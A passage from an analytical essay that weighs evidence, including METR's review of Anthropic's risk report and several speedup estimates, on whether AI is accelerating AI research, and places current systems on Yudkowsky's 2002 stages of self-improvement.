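| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 times | Anthropic's index, with newer unreleased models |
| METR, other analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Reported by Lorica |
| METR, with other companies' models added | 1.4 times | Reported by Lorica |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher | 1.4 times | The same scores, treating one very large model as a one-off jump; reported by Rodriguez |

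Ord's reading is reasonable, since a much bigger training run usually brings a jump that won't recur every year. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

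The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress would appeal to investors. Salvaggio says that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and that METR is close to the industry. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. It had set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its progress, and in August it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In September it still reported no sustained doubling due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe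 from them was low. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's private numbers for August showed a speedup of 1.97 times, and the company says in its latest filing for the share sale that it has now crossed the threshold.

Twice the pace is still far from an intelligence explosion. Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19. If nothing else changes, it will keep rising 19 points a year. In an intelligence explosion, each gain would have to raise the pace again, to 36 points next year and 69 the year after if the ratio stayed the same. METR's headline figure compares one period with another, so by itself it doesn't show whether the pace rose once or will keep rising. METR thought the pace might still be increasing and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it wasn't confident.

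Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak for progress to speed up without more people or computing power. METR measured something different, so its result can't be converted into their figure, but it suggests that the feedback is stronger than some careful observers expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

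The fourth claim is therefore still open. The case for thinking that AI's help would do little to speed up AI research has weakened this year. But so far the acceleration has happened inside companies with large staffs and vast amounts of computing power, on tasks with clear answers, and it has taken months to show up in a trend line.

### Where is this on the 2002 scale?

Yudkowsky's four stages of self-improvement describe a single program and its programmers, so placing today's companies in them is a matter of interpretation. The best fit seems to be the third stage, in which the AI does much of the work while the programmers supply nearly all the creativity. KSL quotes METR's finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance,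 and OpenAI likewise calls people a core part of its research.

There is a good case that AI has reached the fourth stage, in which it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers but less well. Anthropic says that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research work in August, up from almost none earlier in the year. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. The researchers METR interviewed also described early signs of AI contributing independently to several parts of the training process. If ideas that come out of giving Claude ten quick suggestions end up in the next model, then saying that people supply "nearly all the creativity" already gives them too much credit.

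One could also argue for a much lower placing based on Yudkowsky's separate list of stages in understanding code. Most of Claude's intelligence is in its trained weights, and it can hardly recognise the purpose of any part of them, an ability Yudkowsky expected by the second stage. Claude would rank high on the list if judged only on ordinary code, since it can explain what a stack is for and rewrite the program that trains its successor.
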